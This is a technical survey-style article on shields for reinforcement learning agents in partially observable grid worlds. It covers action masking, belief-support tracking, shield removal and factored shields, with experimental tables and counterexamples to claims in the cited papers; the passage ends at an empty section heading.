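At the start of an episode, the belief support contains every state in which the agent might start. Each step then runs as follows:

1. The state estimator updates the support $b$ from the last action and the new observation.
2. The shield returns the set $\nu(b)$ of allowed actions.
3. The network computes a score for every action. Its input is the observation, the support or both.
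4. The program masks every action outside $\nu(b)$, and the agent picks one of the others.
5. The environment carries out the action and returns a reward, from which the agent learns in the usual way.

Carr and colleagues treat the state estimator and the shield as separate aids. An agent can receive the support as an extra input and remain free to take any action. A shielded agent can receive only the raw observation, in which case the program tracks the support only to consult the shield.

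*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) uses the term "pre-shielding" for masking unsafe actions before the agent chooses, and "post-shielding" for replacing an unsafe action after the agent has chosen it. Pre-shielding needs a learning algorithm that accepts a mask, while post-shielding works with any algorithm but needs a rule for choosing the replacement.

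Pranger and Könighofer think that shields are rare in practice mainly because researchers have lacked convenient tools. Their Python library, TempestPy, adds either kind of shield to a standard training environment. It computes shields for models in which the agent sees the state, and the user must supply a function that maps each observation to a model state. In a POMDP no such function exists, because one observation can fit many states. The state estimator, which also uses past information, has to do the mapping instead.

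### Why a masked action's score never changes

A policy network outputs one score $l_a$ per action, called a logit. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum. Masking restricts the calculation to the allowed actions:

$$\pi'(a \mid h) = \frac{[a\in\nu(b)]\;e^{l_a}}{\sum_{a'\in\nu(b)} e^{l_{a'}}}$$

The bracket equals 1 if the shield allows the action and 0 otherwise. In practice, programs replace a blocked action's score with a large negative number, which has the same effect. In methods such as deep Q-learning, whose networks output value estimates, the agent takes the allowed action with the highest estimate and explores by choosing randomly among the allowed actions.

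With a mask, the policy-gradient update uses $\log\pi'(a_t \mid h_t)$ in place of the unmasked log-probability. Its derivative with respect to the score of action $k$ is

$$\frac{\partial \log \pi'(a_t \mid h_t)}{\partial l_k} = \begin{cases} [k=a_t]-\pi'(k \mid h_t) & \text{if the shield allows } k,\\ 0 & \text{if it blocks } k.\end{cases}$$

The second case follows because the score of a blocked action does not appear in $\pi'$, so changing it has no effect.

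Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, give an example with four actions whose scores are equal. The agent takes the first action and receives a reward of 1. Without a mask, the gradient is (0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25). If a mask blocks the third action, the gradient is (0.67, −0.33, 0, −0.33). They prove that this is the correct policy gradient for the masked policy, so masking does not bias the learning. *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026) derives the same zero gradient for masked actions and points out the odd result that a forbidden action keeps its full score, while an allowed action that turns out badly loses some of its score.

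The program must use the masked probabilities for both sampling and learning. When Huang and Ontañón sampled from the masked probabilities but computed the gradient from the unmasked ones, the policy changed much more abruptly from one update to the next. On their largest test map, the agent then needed 49 percent of the training time to solve the task, compared with 18 percent when it used the masked probabilities for both.

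The corridor shows how a zero gradient can affect an agent. Suppose every step reduces the reward slightly and the network receives only the current observation. It then has one score for "right" and one for "up", which apply in all four cells. In $\{1\}$ the shield allows both actions, and training raises the score of "right" because going up wastes a step. In $\{2,3\}$ the shield allows only "up". The masked probability of "up" is 1 whatever the scores are, so both derivatives are zero and the network learns nothing from that step.

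Training therefore produces a network that selects "right" everywhere. This network is optimal behind the shield, because the agent goes right once, the shield forces it to go up, and it exits in two steps. Without the shield, the same network leads the agent into the trap.

Adding the belief support to the network's input would not be enough to prevent this. The network could then distinguish $\{1\}$ from $\{2,3\}$, but training would still not teach it to score "up" above the other actions in $\{2,3\}$. Its scores there would depend on their random starting values and on what the network had learned about other supports.

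### Why not punish unsafe actions instead?

Masking bad actions worked better than leaving them available and penalizing each one with a negative reward in Huang and Ontañón's experiments. They used a simple strategy game in which the agent commands units to harvest resources and most possible commands are invalid. With masking, the agent earned the full return of 40 on every map size. With penalties, the best setting also earned 40 on the smallest map, but no setting earned more than 1 on any larger map.

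Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, explain a large part of this difference. A network uses the same parameters in many situations, so when an action fails in situations the agent meets early in training, the updates lower the action's score both there and in similar situations the agent has not yet met. They prove that the action's probability in these unvisited situations can shrink exponentially with the number of updates.

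In Craftax, a dungeon game with 43 actions, the agent can descend only when it stands on a staircase. During unmasked training, the probability of descending when on a staircase fell from 0.023 to below 0.0001 within 50 million frames. The agent took more than 100 million frames to recover.

The same could happen in the corridor. "Right" is dangerous in 12 of the 15 supports, so an agent that learns from penalties may also avoid it in $\{1\}$, where it is the only way to make progress. A mask prevents this by stopping the agent from trying "right" where it is dangerous, so the agent never learns to avoid it elsewhere.

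### How accurate the partial model must be

The learner in Carr and colleagues' setting does not know the transition probabilities or the rewards in advance. The shield and the state estimator rely on a partial model, which states only which transitions are possible. Let $T$ be the true transition function and $T'$ that of the partial model, with arbitrary positive numbers for its possible transitions. Carr and colleagues give two guarantees, each of which must hold for all states $s$ and $s'$ and all actions $a$:

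- **Reach-avoid shields:** if $T(s' \mid s,a)>0$ exactly when $T'(s' \mid s,a)>0$, then a reach-avoid shield for the partial model is also one for the true POMDP.
- **Avoid shields:** if $T(s' \mid s,a)>0$ implies $T'(s' \mid s,a)>0$, then an avoid shield for the partial model is also one for the true POMDP.

A reach-avoid shield needs a model with exactly the true set of transitions. For an avoid shield, the model must include all the true transitions but can have extra ones. Extra transitions can only add states to the tracked support, so the support still contains the agent's actual state, and the shield is just more cautious than necessary. One sentence in the paper reverses the condition for avoid shields by requiring every transition in the partial model to exist in the true POMDP, but the formal definition is correct.

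In the corridor, the shield becomes unsafe if the partial model omits a possible move. If the agent can occasionally slide three cells but the model lists only moves of one or two, the shield still allows "right" in $\{1,2\}$, because every listed move from there ends in cell 2, 3 or 4. An agent in cell 2 that slides three cells ends up in the trap. If the agent is equally likely to start in cell 1 or cell 2, and one move in 100 is a three-cell slide, then going right first lands it in the trap in one episode out of 200 on average. The state estimator also fails when this happens, because no listed transition leads from $\{1,2\}$ to the trap and the updated support is therefore empty.

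A three-cell slide does not lead to a wrong move when the agent is known to start in cell 1. The slide takes the agent to cell 4, and the program wrongly places it in cell 2 or 3, but the shield makes it go up, which is also the right move from cell 4. A wrong model can therefore go unnoticed through many episodes.

If the partial model had listed the three-cell slide, the shield would have allowed "right" only in $\{1\}$. That stricter shield would also keep the agent safe on a floor where three-cell slides never happen, so including a doubtful transition is sensible when the goal is only to avoid bad states.

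The same caution can undermine the reach part. Suppose the exit above cell 4 is bricked up, but the partial model still lists it. The shield correctly stops an agent that starts in cell 4 from moving right into the trap, so the agent can only keep trying to go up. It stays safe but never gets out, so the shield's guarantee that a fair agent will eventually reach the goal is false.

### Five algorithms on six grid worlds

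Carr and colleagues used small versions of the six problems, with at most 5,976 states. They took both the simulated environment and the shield from the same Storm model, so the partial model was correct by construction.

The agents were trained with five algorithms. PPO and REINFORCE are policy-gradient methods, and REINFORCE, the simplest such method, updates the network after complete episodes. DQN is deep Q-learning, and DDQN is a variant designed to overestimate values less than DQN does. Discrete SAC also learns value estimates, but it rewards the agent for varying its choices.

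Only the SAC agent had a recurrent layer in the main comparison. The others had no memory of their own, so without the state estimator they reacted to the current observation alone. REINFORCE trained for 5,000 episodes and the other algorithms for 100,000 steps. Most episodes had a limit of 100 steps, but Evade allowed 350. Carr and colleagues mostly kept the library's default settings and did not tune them for each problem.

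Rewards were sparse, meaning the agent received most or all of its reward at the end of an episode. In Obstacle, for example, the agent gained 1,000 points for reaching the exit, lost 1,000 for entering a trap, and lost 1 for each move.

The table gives the number of episodes in which REINFORCE agents violated the safety specification, averaged over the six problems. An episode can contain at most one violation.

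| Setting | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

Without a shield, the agents violated the specification in 63 percent of the 5,000 training episodes. The zeros in the second row match the theorem's prediction for a correct model.

Violation counts do not show whether the agent achieved anything. In Avoid, an unshielded agent learned to spend all 100 steps in a corner that the patrols could not reach. It scored −100, when the best possible score was 991. The 2025 paper by Carr and colleagues on splitting shields also reports success rates. Unshielded agents completed 25 percent of runs during training and 40 percent afterward, compared with 90 and 95 percent for shielded agents. The paper does not independently confirm the earlier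 results, because it repeats the figures of 3,153 and 1,023 violations exactly, although it describes only four of the six problems.

If the 1,023 violations after training also come from 5,000 episodes, they amount to about 20 percent. Since 40 percent of episodes succeeded, the trained agents would have neither failed nor reached the goal in the remaining 40 percent or so, as in the corner of Avoid.

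### Why shielded agents learn faster

The shield also sped up learning. Carr and colleagues explain this with a sketch of an environment in which the first action takes the agent to one of three regions. One is a harmless dead end, another always leads to the goal, and the third carries a small probability of reaching a bad state. An untrained agent that chooses at random enters the region that always leads to the goal in only a third of its episodes.

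An unshielded agent may also take a long time to learn which region is best. It never receives a penalty in the dead end, and it usually receives a reward in the risky region, sometimes sooner than it would in the good one. A reach-avoid shield blocks the first step into the dead end or the risky region, so the agent collects useful experience in every episode.

In Obstacle, an agent that moved at random without a shield lasted about 12 steps before it crashed, and about 95 percent of its episodes ended with a large loss. A shielded agent that moved at random could not crash and reached the goal after about 47 steps on average, so the learning algorithm had successful episodes from the start.

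DQN and DDQN did not make good use of this advantage and had trouble finding the best policy even with a shield. Carr and colleagues suggest that these agents may have had too little data to learn to interpret the belief supports.

### Is it the information or the enforcement?

A shielded agent benefits from knowledge about the model in two ways. The shield blocks dangerous actions, and the network may receive the belief support as an input. The input alone might be enough, and it would take less computation because tracking the support doesn't require computing a winning region.

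The support can help. In one of Carr and colleagues' examples, the agent sees an orange or blue signal early on and must choose between two actions much later, depending on the color. An agent without memory cannot solve this task, but the support shows which signal the agent saw. The support also helped shielded agents. In Obstacle, a shielded REINFORCE agent needed about 2,000 episodes to learn what its observations implied, but learned much faster when given the support.

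But the support describes only where the agent might be, not what will happen if it acts. An unshielded agent still has to take a dangerous action to learn that it is dangerous, and even then it may decide the risk is worthwhile. In one Obstacle episode, a DQN agent that might have been in either of two columns estimated the value of going south at 784, higher than for any other move. South was a very good move from one column but could lead to a collision from the other. The agent went south and hit a trap. When the support contained only cells in the dangerous column, the estimate for south was −456.

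In a more direct test, an unshielded agent received the observation, the belief support and the shield's list of allowed actions as inputs. It had all the information the shield would have used, but was free to ignore it. The agent still did far worse in Obstacle than a shielded agent that received only the observation, so most of the shield's benefit in this problem came from enforcing the list of allowed actions.

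Carr and colleagues also changed the problems themselves to find out what makes them hard:

- **Full observability:** when the agent could see the state, REINFORCE quickly learned the best policy in all six problems, even without a shield. The main difficulty was therefore the missing information.
- **Dense reward:** when the agent also earned reward for getting closer to its target, it improved faster during the first 1,000 episodes. Its final performance could be worse than with the original reward, apparently because the extra reward encouraged unshielded agents to take risks.

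With either change, shielded agents still earned more than unshielded ones.

### When a shield helps little or does harm

The shield made little difference in Evade, the problem with the faster robot. It often blocked no actions. When it did block one, the agent usually had an equally good alternative, or could scan the grid, which reduced the number of possible states and made more actions safe. Many of the blocked actions also had only a tiny chance of causing a collision, so an unshielded agent that took them rarely lost any reward.

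The agent's main difficulty was reaching its destination. Moving at random, it arrived in about 1 percent of episodes without the shield and 8 percent with it, so a learner sees very few rewards even with the shield.

In Refuel, the shield can reduce the agent's reward. The rover cannot be sure how far each move will take it. If it might run out of energy before the next station, the shield makes it turn back and recharge, so it may need several attempts to get through. When episodes were very short, the shielded agent ran out of time. An unshielded agent risked running out of energy and often reached the goal in under 13 steps, earning more reward by violating the specification. The difference disappeared with longer episodes, because the shielded agent could keep trying until it got through.

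A shield that blocks more actions than necessary can limit agents' performance even after training. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) studies teams in which each agent has its own shield. One of the shields restricted movement so much that trained agents did only slightly better than agents that acted at random behind the same shield.

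However, shielding does not always reduce performance. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen et al., 2025) studies safety filters, which, like post-shields, replace unsafe actions with safe ones. It assumes that the agent sees the full state, that every episode starts in a safe state, and that the filter changes only actions that could lead to a state from which safety is no longer certain. Under these conditions, an agent trained and run with the same filter can do as well as the best safe policy.

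The proof relies mainly on the fact that the filter makes every policy safe and leaves already safe policies unchanged. Searching over all policies with the filter in place is therefore the same as searching over all safe policies.

This does not contradict the results from Refuel. Oh and colleagues compare the agent only with other safe policies, and the unshielded rover did better by being unsafe. Their theorem also concerns rewards over an unlimited time, so it does not apply to an agent that has to stop after 13 steps. Two of the theorem's conditions are hard to meet in a POMDP, because the agent does not see the state and a shield from the algorithm of Junges and colleagues may be stricter than necessary.

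### Taking the shield away

A shield may be worth removing after training because it can be too strict, especially if the bad states are undesirable but not dangerous. Another reason is that an agent consisting only of a neural network is easier to analyse with tools that verify networks.

Carr and colleagues trained agents behind a shield for 1,000 episodes and then removed it, either all at once or gradually, by applying it with a probability $p$ that fell from 1 to 0. Gradual removal gives the agent a chance to learn what it could not learn behind a mask. In the corridor, an agent with support $\{2,3\}$ could sometimes go right and would occasionally end up in the trap. The loss would then lower the score of "right", which no update could do while the mask was on.

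Sudden removal of the shield led to 1,867 violations during learning, compared with 3,153 for agents that never had a shield. Part of this difference arises because the first 1,000 episodes were free of violations by design. If all 1,867 occurred in the other 4,000 episodes, the rate was 47 percent, compared with 63 percent for the unshielded agents. An agent that suddenly loses its shield therefore has to learn much of what the shield had been doing.

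Gradual removal worked far better, with 27 violations during learning and 5 afterward. The 27 violations are hard to interpret because the shield was still active part of the time, and reducing $p$ more slowly would have kept it active for longer. The 5 later violations show that the agents had learned to avoid most of the dangerous actions. But Carr and colleagues go too far in their abstract when they state that the agents "remain safe" after initial training with a shield. They are more accurate in the body of the paper, where they acknowledge that gradual removal does not prevent every violation.

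Even a rare mistake matters if the agent acts for long enough. An agent that chooses a dangerous action with probability 0.001 at each step will choose at least one in about 10 percent of 100-step episodes.

The agents also continued to receive the belief support after losing the shield, since their networks could not run without this input. They therefore still needed a partial model and a program to track the support while they acted.

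Other researchers have studied removal in different settings. Huang and Ontañón switched off the mask in their strategy game, where an invalid command wastes a turn but does no damage. Zabounidis and colleagues did the same in Craftax. To compensate, they trained the network to predict valid actions while it learned to play, and used the predictions as a mask when the true one was no longer available.

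In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) trained simulated drones to fly a figure eight while a filter replaced each unsafe command with the nearest safe one. They penalized each correction by subtracting its squared size, multiplied by a weight $\alpha$, from the reward.

| Study | Task | Return with the mask or filter | Return without it |
|---|---|---|---|
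| Huang and Ontañón | Strategy game, smallest map | 40.0 | 33.5 |
| Huang and Ontañón | Strategy game, largest map | 40.0 | 17.4 |
| Zabounidis and colleagues | Craftax, recurrent agent | 38.3 | −0.9 |
| Zabounidis and colleagues | Craftax, recurrent agent that predicts valid actions | 38.1 | 36.4 (with the predicted mask) |
| Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues | Drone, $\alpha=1$ | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues | Drone, $\alpha=10$ | 210.7 | 210.7 |

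The collapse in Craftax is expected, given the zero gradient. Zabounidis and colleagues found that in masked training, a network's internal activity was almost the same whether an action was valid or not, with a correlation of about 0.8 or higher. Training the network to predict validity reduced the correlation to about 0.4. The recurrent agent collapsed as completely as the one without memory, so memory alone did not solve the problem.

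Learned predictions cannot replace a shield's guarantee. The predictor was correct about 99 percent of the time, but an error about a dangerous action could still be disastrous. Under partial observability, it would also need enough information to infer the belief support, which determines whether an action is safe.

Drones trained with $\alpha=10$ had the same average return with and without the filter. But every group of drones violated the safety constraints once the filter was removed, although groups with higher penalties did so less often. Penalizing corrections also can't be applied directly to masking, because an agent behind a mask never proposes a blocked action, so there is nothing to correct or penalize.

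Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues advise keeping the filter on in deployment. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), which trains robots for a competitive touchdown game, does this and treats using the same filter in training and deployment as critical. Its robots learn tactics that rarely trigger the filter but work only while it is in place.

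## Splitting the shield so that it scales

The time needed to compute a shield grows so fast with the size of the model that an Obstacle grid with 401 states can exceed the time limit. One remedy is to divide the model into submodels, solve each one separately and combine the results while the agent acts. Sheng, Parker and Feng did this for agents that plan, and Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu did it for agents that learn. Combining the results is harder than dividing the model, because an agent that doesn't know its state may not know which submodel it is in either.

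### Shields in an online planner

In *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding*, Sheng, Parker and Feng shield an agent that has no trained policy. Before every action it plans afresh with Partially Observable Monte Carlo Planning (POMCP), an algorithm that searches a tree of possible futures. The root of the tree is the agent's history so far, and the branches are further actions and observations. POMCP does not compute the belief exactly. It represents it by a collection of sampled states, called particles, and repeats the following steps many thousands of times:

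1. Draw a state from the particles at the root.
2. Move down the tree in simulation. At a history $h$ that already has a node with branches, choose the action $a$ with the highest value of $V(ha)+c\sqrt{\log N(h)/N(ha)}$, where $V$ is the average return of earlier simulations and $N$ counts visits. The second term favors actions that the search has rarely tried.
3. At the edge of the tree, add new nodes and continue with random actions down to a fixed depth.
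4. Update the averages and counts along the path.

The agent then takes the action with the highest average, receives an observation and starts again.

Sheng and colleagues illustrate the danger with a grid of four rooms in which each move takes a robot one cell with probability 0.8 and two cells with probability 0.2. Reaching the flag adds 1,000 points and hitting an obstacle subtracts only 5, so the penalty has little effect on the planner's choices, and in their example the planner drives the robot into an obstacle.

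The paper compares two ways of adding a shield. The first, prior pruning, checks the actions once, before the search begins. For each action, the program simulates a successor of every particle and checks whether the resulting belief supports lie in the winning region. Suppose the robot is in column 2 or 3 of the top row and there is an obstacle in column 5. Going east could take the robot to column 5, so the program removes "east" from the actions at the root.

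On-the-fly backtracking checks every step of every simulation. Whenever a simulated action leads to a new state, the program adds that state to the particles of the node it reaches. If the enlarged set is not in the winning region, the program cuts off the branch for that action.

Prior pruning and backtracking both block unsafe actions at the root, but they estimate the value of the remaining actions differently. With prior pruning, simulations can still run through obstacles further down the tree, so an action may look attractive because it starts a short route that the shield will block two moves later. Backtracking averages only over routes that the shield would permit.

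Approximating the belief with particles weakens the guarantee of either method. If the belief gives a state a probability of 1 in 10,000, a random sample of 10,000 particles misses that state 37 percent of the time, and the shield then checks a support that omits it. Sheng and colleagues acknowledge this risk for prior pruning and rely on having enough particles. An exact state estimator, like the one that runs beside a shielded learner, would remove the risk.

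### Winning regions room by room

A centralized shield uses one winning region for the whole model. For a factored shield, Sheng and colleagues split the model into submodels, such as the four rooms. Each submodel also contains its outlets, which are the cells outside the room that the robot can reach in one move. Outlets are absorbing, so a robot that enters one stays there.

The algorithm works backward from the flag. It first computes a winning region for the room that contains the flag, then moves to the neighboring rooms. If some of a room's outlets form a winning support in the next room, those outlets become the room's goal, and the algorithm computes a winning region for reaching them. Whenever a room's region changes, its neighbors go back into a queue. The algorithm stops when the queue is empty, and the factored shield uses the union of all the regions.

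The outlets together must form a winning support. Checking them one at a time is not enough, because the union of two winning supports may not be winning.

This procedure can miss states from which the robot could safely reach the flag. In one example, the robot stands just inside the second room. It might hit an obstacle if it goes east or south, so its only safe move is back west into the first room. From there it can go east again and may slide past the dangerous spot. The robot can win from the cell on either side of the doorway only by going through the cell on the other side. The algorithm adds a cell only if that cell has a route through cells already known to be winning, so it adds neither. A computation on the whole model considers both rooms at once, so it finds the loop.

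The experiments used adapted versions of Obstacle, Refuel and Rocks, with 40,000 simulations per move and a limit of one hour for computing a winning region. The table shows average returns over ten runs and, for the unshielded planner, the average number of visits to unsafe states.

| Problem | States | No shield | Unsafe visits without shield | Centralized, pruning | Centralized, backtracking | Factored, pruning | Factored, backtracking |
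|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle 9 | 82 | 974.0 | 1.9 | 944.0 | 962.0 | 939.3 | 964.0 |
| Refuel 6, 8 | 272 | 861.4 | 20.4 | 795.9 | 939.9 | 912.8 | 917.8 |
| Refuel 9, 6 | 470 | 741.9 | 40.0 | −261.6 | 904.5 | −259.6 | 760.8 |
| Refuel 12, 8 | 1,081 | −199.0 | 192.1 | out of time | out of time | −248.4 | 933.6 |
| Rocks 6, 3 | 4,157 | 1,001.1 | 0.7 | 492.6 | 1,020.9 | 840.6 | 1,062.3 |
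| Rocks 8, 4 | 37,000 | 1,013.3 | 0.5 | out of time | out of time | 406.6 | 1,091.5 |
| Rocks 9, 6 | 1.2 million | 1,008.0 | 1.9 | out of time | out of time | −119.0 | 540.4 |

No shielded agent visited an unsafe state. Planning took at most 1.41 seconds per move with a shield and 1.54 seconds without one. Agents with backtracking had higher returns than agents with prior pruning in every row. The gap was by far the largest in the larger Refuel problems, where agents with prior pruning ended with negative returns.

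On the largest Rocks problem, the best shielded agent earned about half as much reward as the unshielded one. Smaller differences may be due to chance. In Rocks 6, 3, for instance, the factored shield did better than the centralized one, although splitting the model should not give the agent extra safe routes.

The largest Rocks model is about 290 times the size of the largest one on which the centralized method finished. The ratio might be lower if Sheng and colleagues had tested Rocks models between 4,157 and 37,000 states.

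### Cutting the model for a learning agent

Carr and colleagues use a similar split in their 2025 paper to shield agents that learn by deep reinforcement learning. They divide the states of the POMDP into core sets $S_1,\dots,S_n$, which may overlap but must cover every state. Each submodel contains its core set and everything the agent can reach from it in one step:

$$\hat S_i = S_i \cup \mathrm{succ}(S_i)$$

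The extra states are called interface states. Like the outlets of Sheng and colleagues, they are absorbing, because another submodel covers what happens after the agent crosses the border.

Each submodel also gets its own specification. Its bad states are the whole model's bad states in $\hat S_i$, including those just across the border. If the goal lies in the core set, it is also the submodel's goal. Otherwise, the submodel's goal is to reach interface states in a neighboring submodel that lies on a route to the real goal. The algorithm of Junges and colleagues then computes a shield $\nu_i$ for each submodel, and the computations can run in parallel.

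While the agent acts, each sub-shield needs the set of its own states that the agent might be in. The paper first describes a separate estimator for every submodel, which uses only that submodel's transitions, and states that the local supports $B_i$ always together make up the support of the whole model. This holds only if each estimator also receives information about arrivals from outside, because transitions into a region start in other regions. The running system, as the paper describes it, avoids this problem by tracking the whole support $b$ and giving each sub-shield the part in its region.

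The combined shield allows an action only if every sub-shield allows it:

$$\nu(b)=\bigcap_{i=1}^{n}\nu_i(B_i)$$

If the agent might be on either side of a border, the action must be acceptable on both sides. A sub-shield whose part of the support is empty has to allow every action, or the intersection of the sub-shields' allowed actions would almost always be empty.

### Why no allowed action is unsafe

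The paper's main theorem is that the combined shield keeps the agent out of all bad states. For the proof, suppose the current support contains no bad state and every sub-shield allows action $a$. Take any state $s$ in the support. Since the core sets cover the model, $s$ belongs to some $S_i$ and therefore to $B_i$. Every successor of $s$ under $a$ belongs to $\hat S_i$, because the submodel includes all successors of its core states. If one of them were bad, it would also be bad in submodel $i$, and $\nu_i$ would have blocked $a$. The new support therefore contains no bad state, and the same argument applies to the next step.

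This explains why the interface states are needed. Without them, a sub-shield would not see a trap on the first cell across the border.

The theorem does not show that an allowed action always remains. If the sub-shields together block every action, they still allow no unsafe action, but the agent has no action it may take.

### A belief with no allowed action

This can happen with only two regions. In a new row of five cells, the agent starts in cell 1, cell 3 is a trap and cell 5 is the exit. Cells 2 and 4 look the same.

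| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | | trap | | exit |

From cell 1, "right" takes the agent to cell 2 or, if it slides over the trap, to cell 4. "Left" does nothing in cell 1. In cells 2 and 4, both actions move the agent exactly one cell. Region A contains cells 1, 2 and 3, and region B contains cells 4 and 5.

Region A's submodel includes cell 4 as an absorbing interface state, so its sub-shield allows "right" in cell 1. If the agent lands in cell 2, it can go back left. If it lands in cell 4, it counts as safe in the submodel whatever it does next. Region B's sub-shield does not block the move because the agent is not in region B yet.

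After the move, the agent's support is $\{2,4\}$. Region A's sub-shield receives cell 2 and allows only "left", while Region B's receives cell 4 and allows only "right", so the intersection of their allowed actions is empty.

An avoid shield for the whole model would have blocked "right" in cell 1, since $\{2,4\}$ is a losing support: each action leads into the trap from one of the two cells. The agent would stay safely in cell 1 forever. Here the absorbing interface states make the border look safer than it is, although Carr and colleagues describe them as a conservative overapproximation.

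An empty intersection can also cause a software bug. If the program masks blocked actions by giving them all the same large negative score, every action becomes equally probable, and the agent chooses at random among the blocked actions. The program needs an explicit rule for this case, such as ending the episode, and the paper does not describe one.

The same example shows a gap in the factored method of Sheng and colleagues. They state a lemma that the union of their regions is a productive winning region of the whole model. But $\{2,4\}$ is winning in region A's submodel, since going left eventually brings the agent to the outlet in cell 4, where it stays. In the full model, an agent in cell 4 that goes left falls into the trap. Their planner would block both actions, so the agent would be stuck but safe. The lemma holds if the agent can always tell which room it is in, because no support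 then contains cells from more than one room.

### How other methods rule out empty intersections

A shield for the whole model does not have this problem if its region is deadlock-free. *Shielding in Resource-Constrained Goal POMDPs* (2022), which combined shields with POMCP earlier, constructs such a shield for agents that must reach a goal without running out of a resource such as fuel. The shield allows at least one action at the start exactly when some policy completes the task safely, but the algorithm takes time proportional to $2^{|S|}$ multiplied by a polynomial.

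Empty action sets are a central problem in research on teams of agents, because each agent has its own shield and the shields can conflict. In *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024) combine two shields only if they are compatible, meaning that they share at least one allowed action in every state. Their example is a line of cars that must keep their distance from each other. A middle car's shield can't guarantee this alone, since the car behind might crash into it. Each shield therefore assumes that the car behind behaves safely, which that car's own shield guarantees. In their case studies, splitting the computation this way reduced it from hours to seconds.

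*Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2024) requires each agent's shield to always allow at least one action. In one of its examples, two agents must choose the same action in one state and opposite actions in another, but only the first agent can tell the states apart. If the shield fixes the first agent's action, no single action by the second agent is safe in both states. If it fixes the second agent's action instead, the first can adapt to the state. Both arrangements are safe when each state is considered separately, so the algorithm has to consider the states together to choose between them, which it does with a SAT solver. Whether suitable shields exist is undecidable in general, so the algorithm sometimes fails even when a solution exists.

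Even nonempty sets can leave out the best behavior. In *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026) describe two agents that each choose 0 or 1, where only the joint choice of 1 and 1 is unsafe. If each shield must be safe whatever the other agent does, both agents can choose only 0. If the second agent promises always to choose 0, the first can choose 1. They check such sets of promises together before training and let the learner select the set that earns the most reward. Their agents see the full state, so the method doesn't solve the case of a single agent that is unsure of its position.

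In some experiments, shields often leave agents with no safe actions. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* counts these cases separately from collisions for agents that move at random. With three agents on a 4×4 grid that could see one cell away, the more permissive shield prevented every collision but ran out of safe actions in 41 percent of runs. When the agents could see two cells away, this fell to 2 percent. A stricter shield never ran out of safe actions, but the agents all reached their targets in less than 1 percent of runs.

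A shield for the whole model can also end up allowing no action. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) tested a support-based shield on a version of Obstacle with 50 states and only three observations. The agent got stuck in 98 to 99 percent of runs because the states it might have been in required different actions. Here the task itself may leave no completely safe option, whereas in the five-cell example the agent could have stayed safe, but the combined shield allowed it to walk into a dead end.

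### The reach part is a procedure

For reach-avoid specifications, Carr and colleagues give a procedure but no theorem. The procedure builds a graph of which submodels connect to which, follows a path through it to the goal, and sets the local goals along that path. It chooses them from the connections alone, whereas Sheng and colleagues check that the next room can be won from an outlet before making that outlet a goal.

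To prepare each submodel for the agent's arrival, the method adds states from which the agent can enter it and includes them in the submodel's initial support. This should help at many borders between submodels, but it doesn't prove that the sub-shields together lead the agent to the goal.

The five-cell row is a case that such a proof would have to exclude. Within region A, an agent can reach cell 4 with probability one by going right from cell 1 and coming back whenever it lands in cell 2. Within region B, an agent that knows it is in cell 4 can walk to the exit. Both local specifications are achievable, but no policy achieves the whole specification, because the agent doesn't know when it has reached cell 4.

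### Synthesis times and the size claim

Carr and colleagues chose all their submodels by hand. They cut Obstacle and Refuel into four quadrants. For Evade and Intercept they used 16 submodels, one for each combination of the agent's quadrant and the other robot's. Each computation could take up to 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. In the table, the submodel size is the paper's figure for an individual submodel, and the last column is the total time for all submodels.

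| Problem | States in whole model | Time for single shield (s) | States in submodel | Time for sub-shields (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle 6 | 37 | 1 | 26 | 2 |
| Obstacle 10 | 101 | 598 | 50 | 55 |
| Obstacle 16 | 257 | 6,314 | 101 | 1,504 |
| Obstacle 20 | 401 | out of time | 145 | 1,605 |
| Refuel 10, 12 | 1,201 | 816 | 651 | 150 |
| Refuel 16, 18 | 4,609 | out of time | 1,235 | 860 |
| Evade 8, 2 | 10,368 | 1,510 | 2,501 | 213 |
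| Evade 10, 2 | 16,391 | out of time | 7,121 | 1,609 |
| Evade 16, 2 | not built in time | out of time | 14,501 | 9,601 |
| Intercept 10, 1 | 9,690 | 1,861 | 4,705 | 450 |
| Intercept 16, 1 | 49,235 | out of time | 10,032 | 4,601 |

On the larger problems that both methods finished, splitting the shield made the computation roughly 4 to 11 times faster. It was slower on the smallest Obstacle grid. Splitting also solved five problems on which the single shield ran out of time.

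Splitting does not change how the computation time for each piece grows with its size. Obstacle 16 has submodels of 101 states and took 1,504 seconds in total, while Obstacle 10, a single model of 101 states, took 598 seconds. If the number of quadrants is fixed, the pieces grow with the grid and eventually become too large. Much larger grids would need more pieces, which creates more borders.

The printed state counts don't support the abstract's claim that the agents remain safe in environments "two orders of magnitude larger" than those that other methods can handle. The largest model for which the single shield finished has 10,368 states. Among models with a printed total, the largest solved by splitting has 49,235 states, 4.7 times as many. Within individual problems, the ratio ranges from about 1.6 for Obstacle to 5.1 for Intercept.

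Evade 16, 2 is the only model whose total number of states the paper doesn't report. If its 16 submodels average 14,501 states each, the whole model has at most 232,016 states, since every state belongs to at least one submodel. That upper bound would be 22 times the single shield's record, well short of 100 times. The number of belief supports may have grown by far more than a factor of 100, but the paper doesn't report it.

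### Learning behind sub-shields

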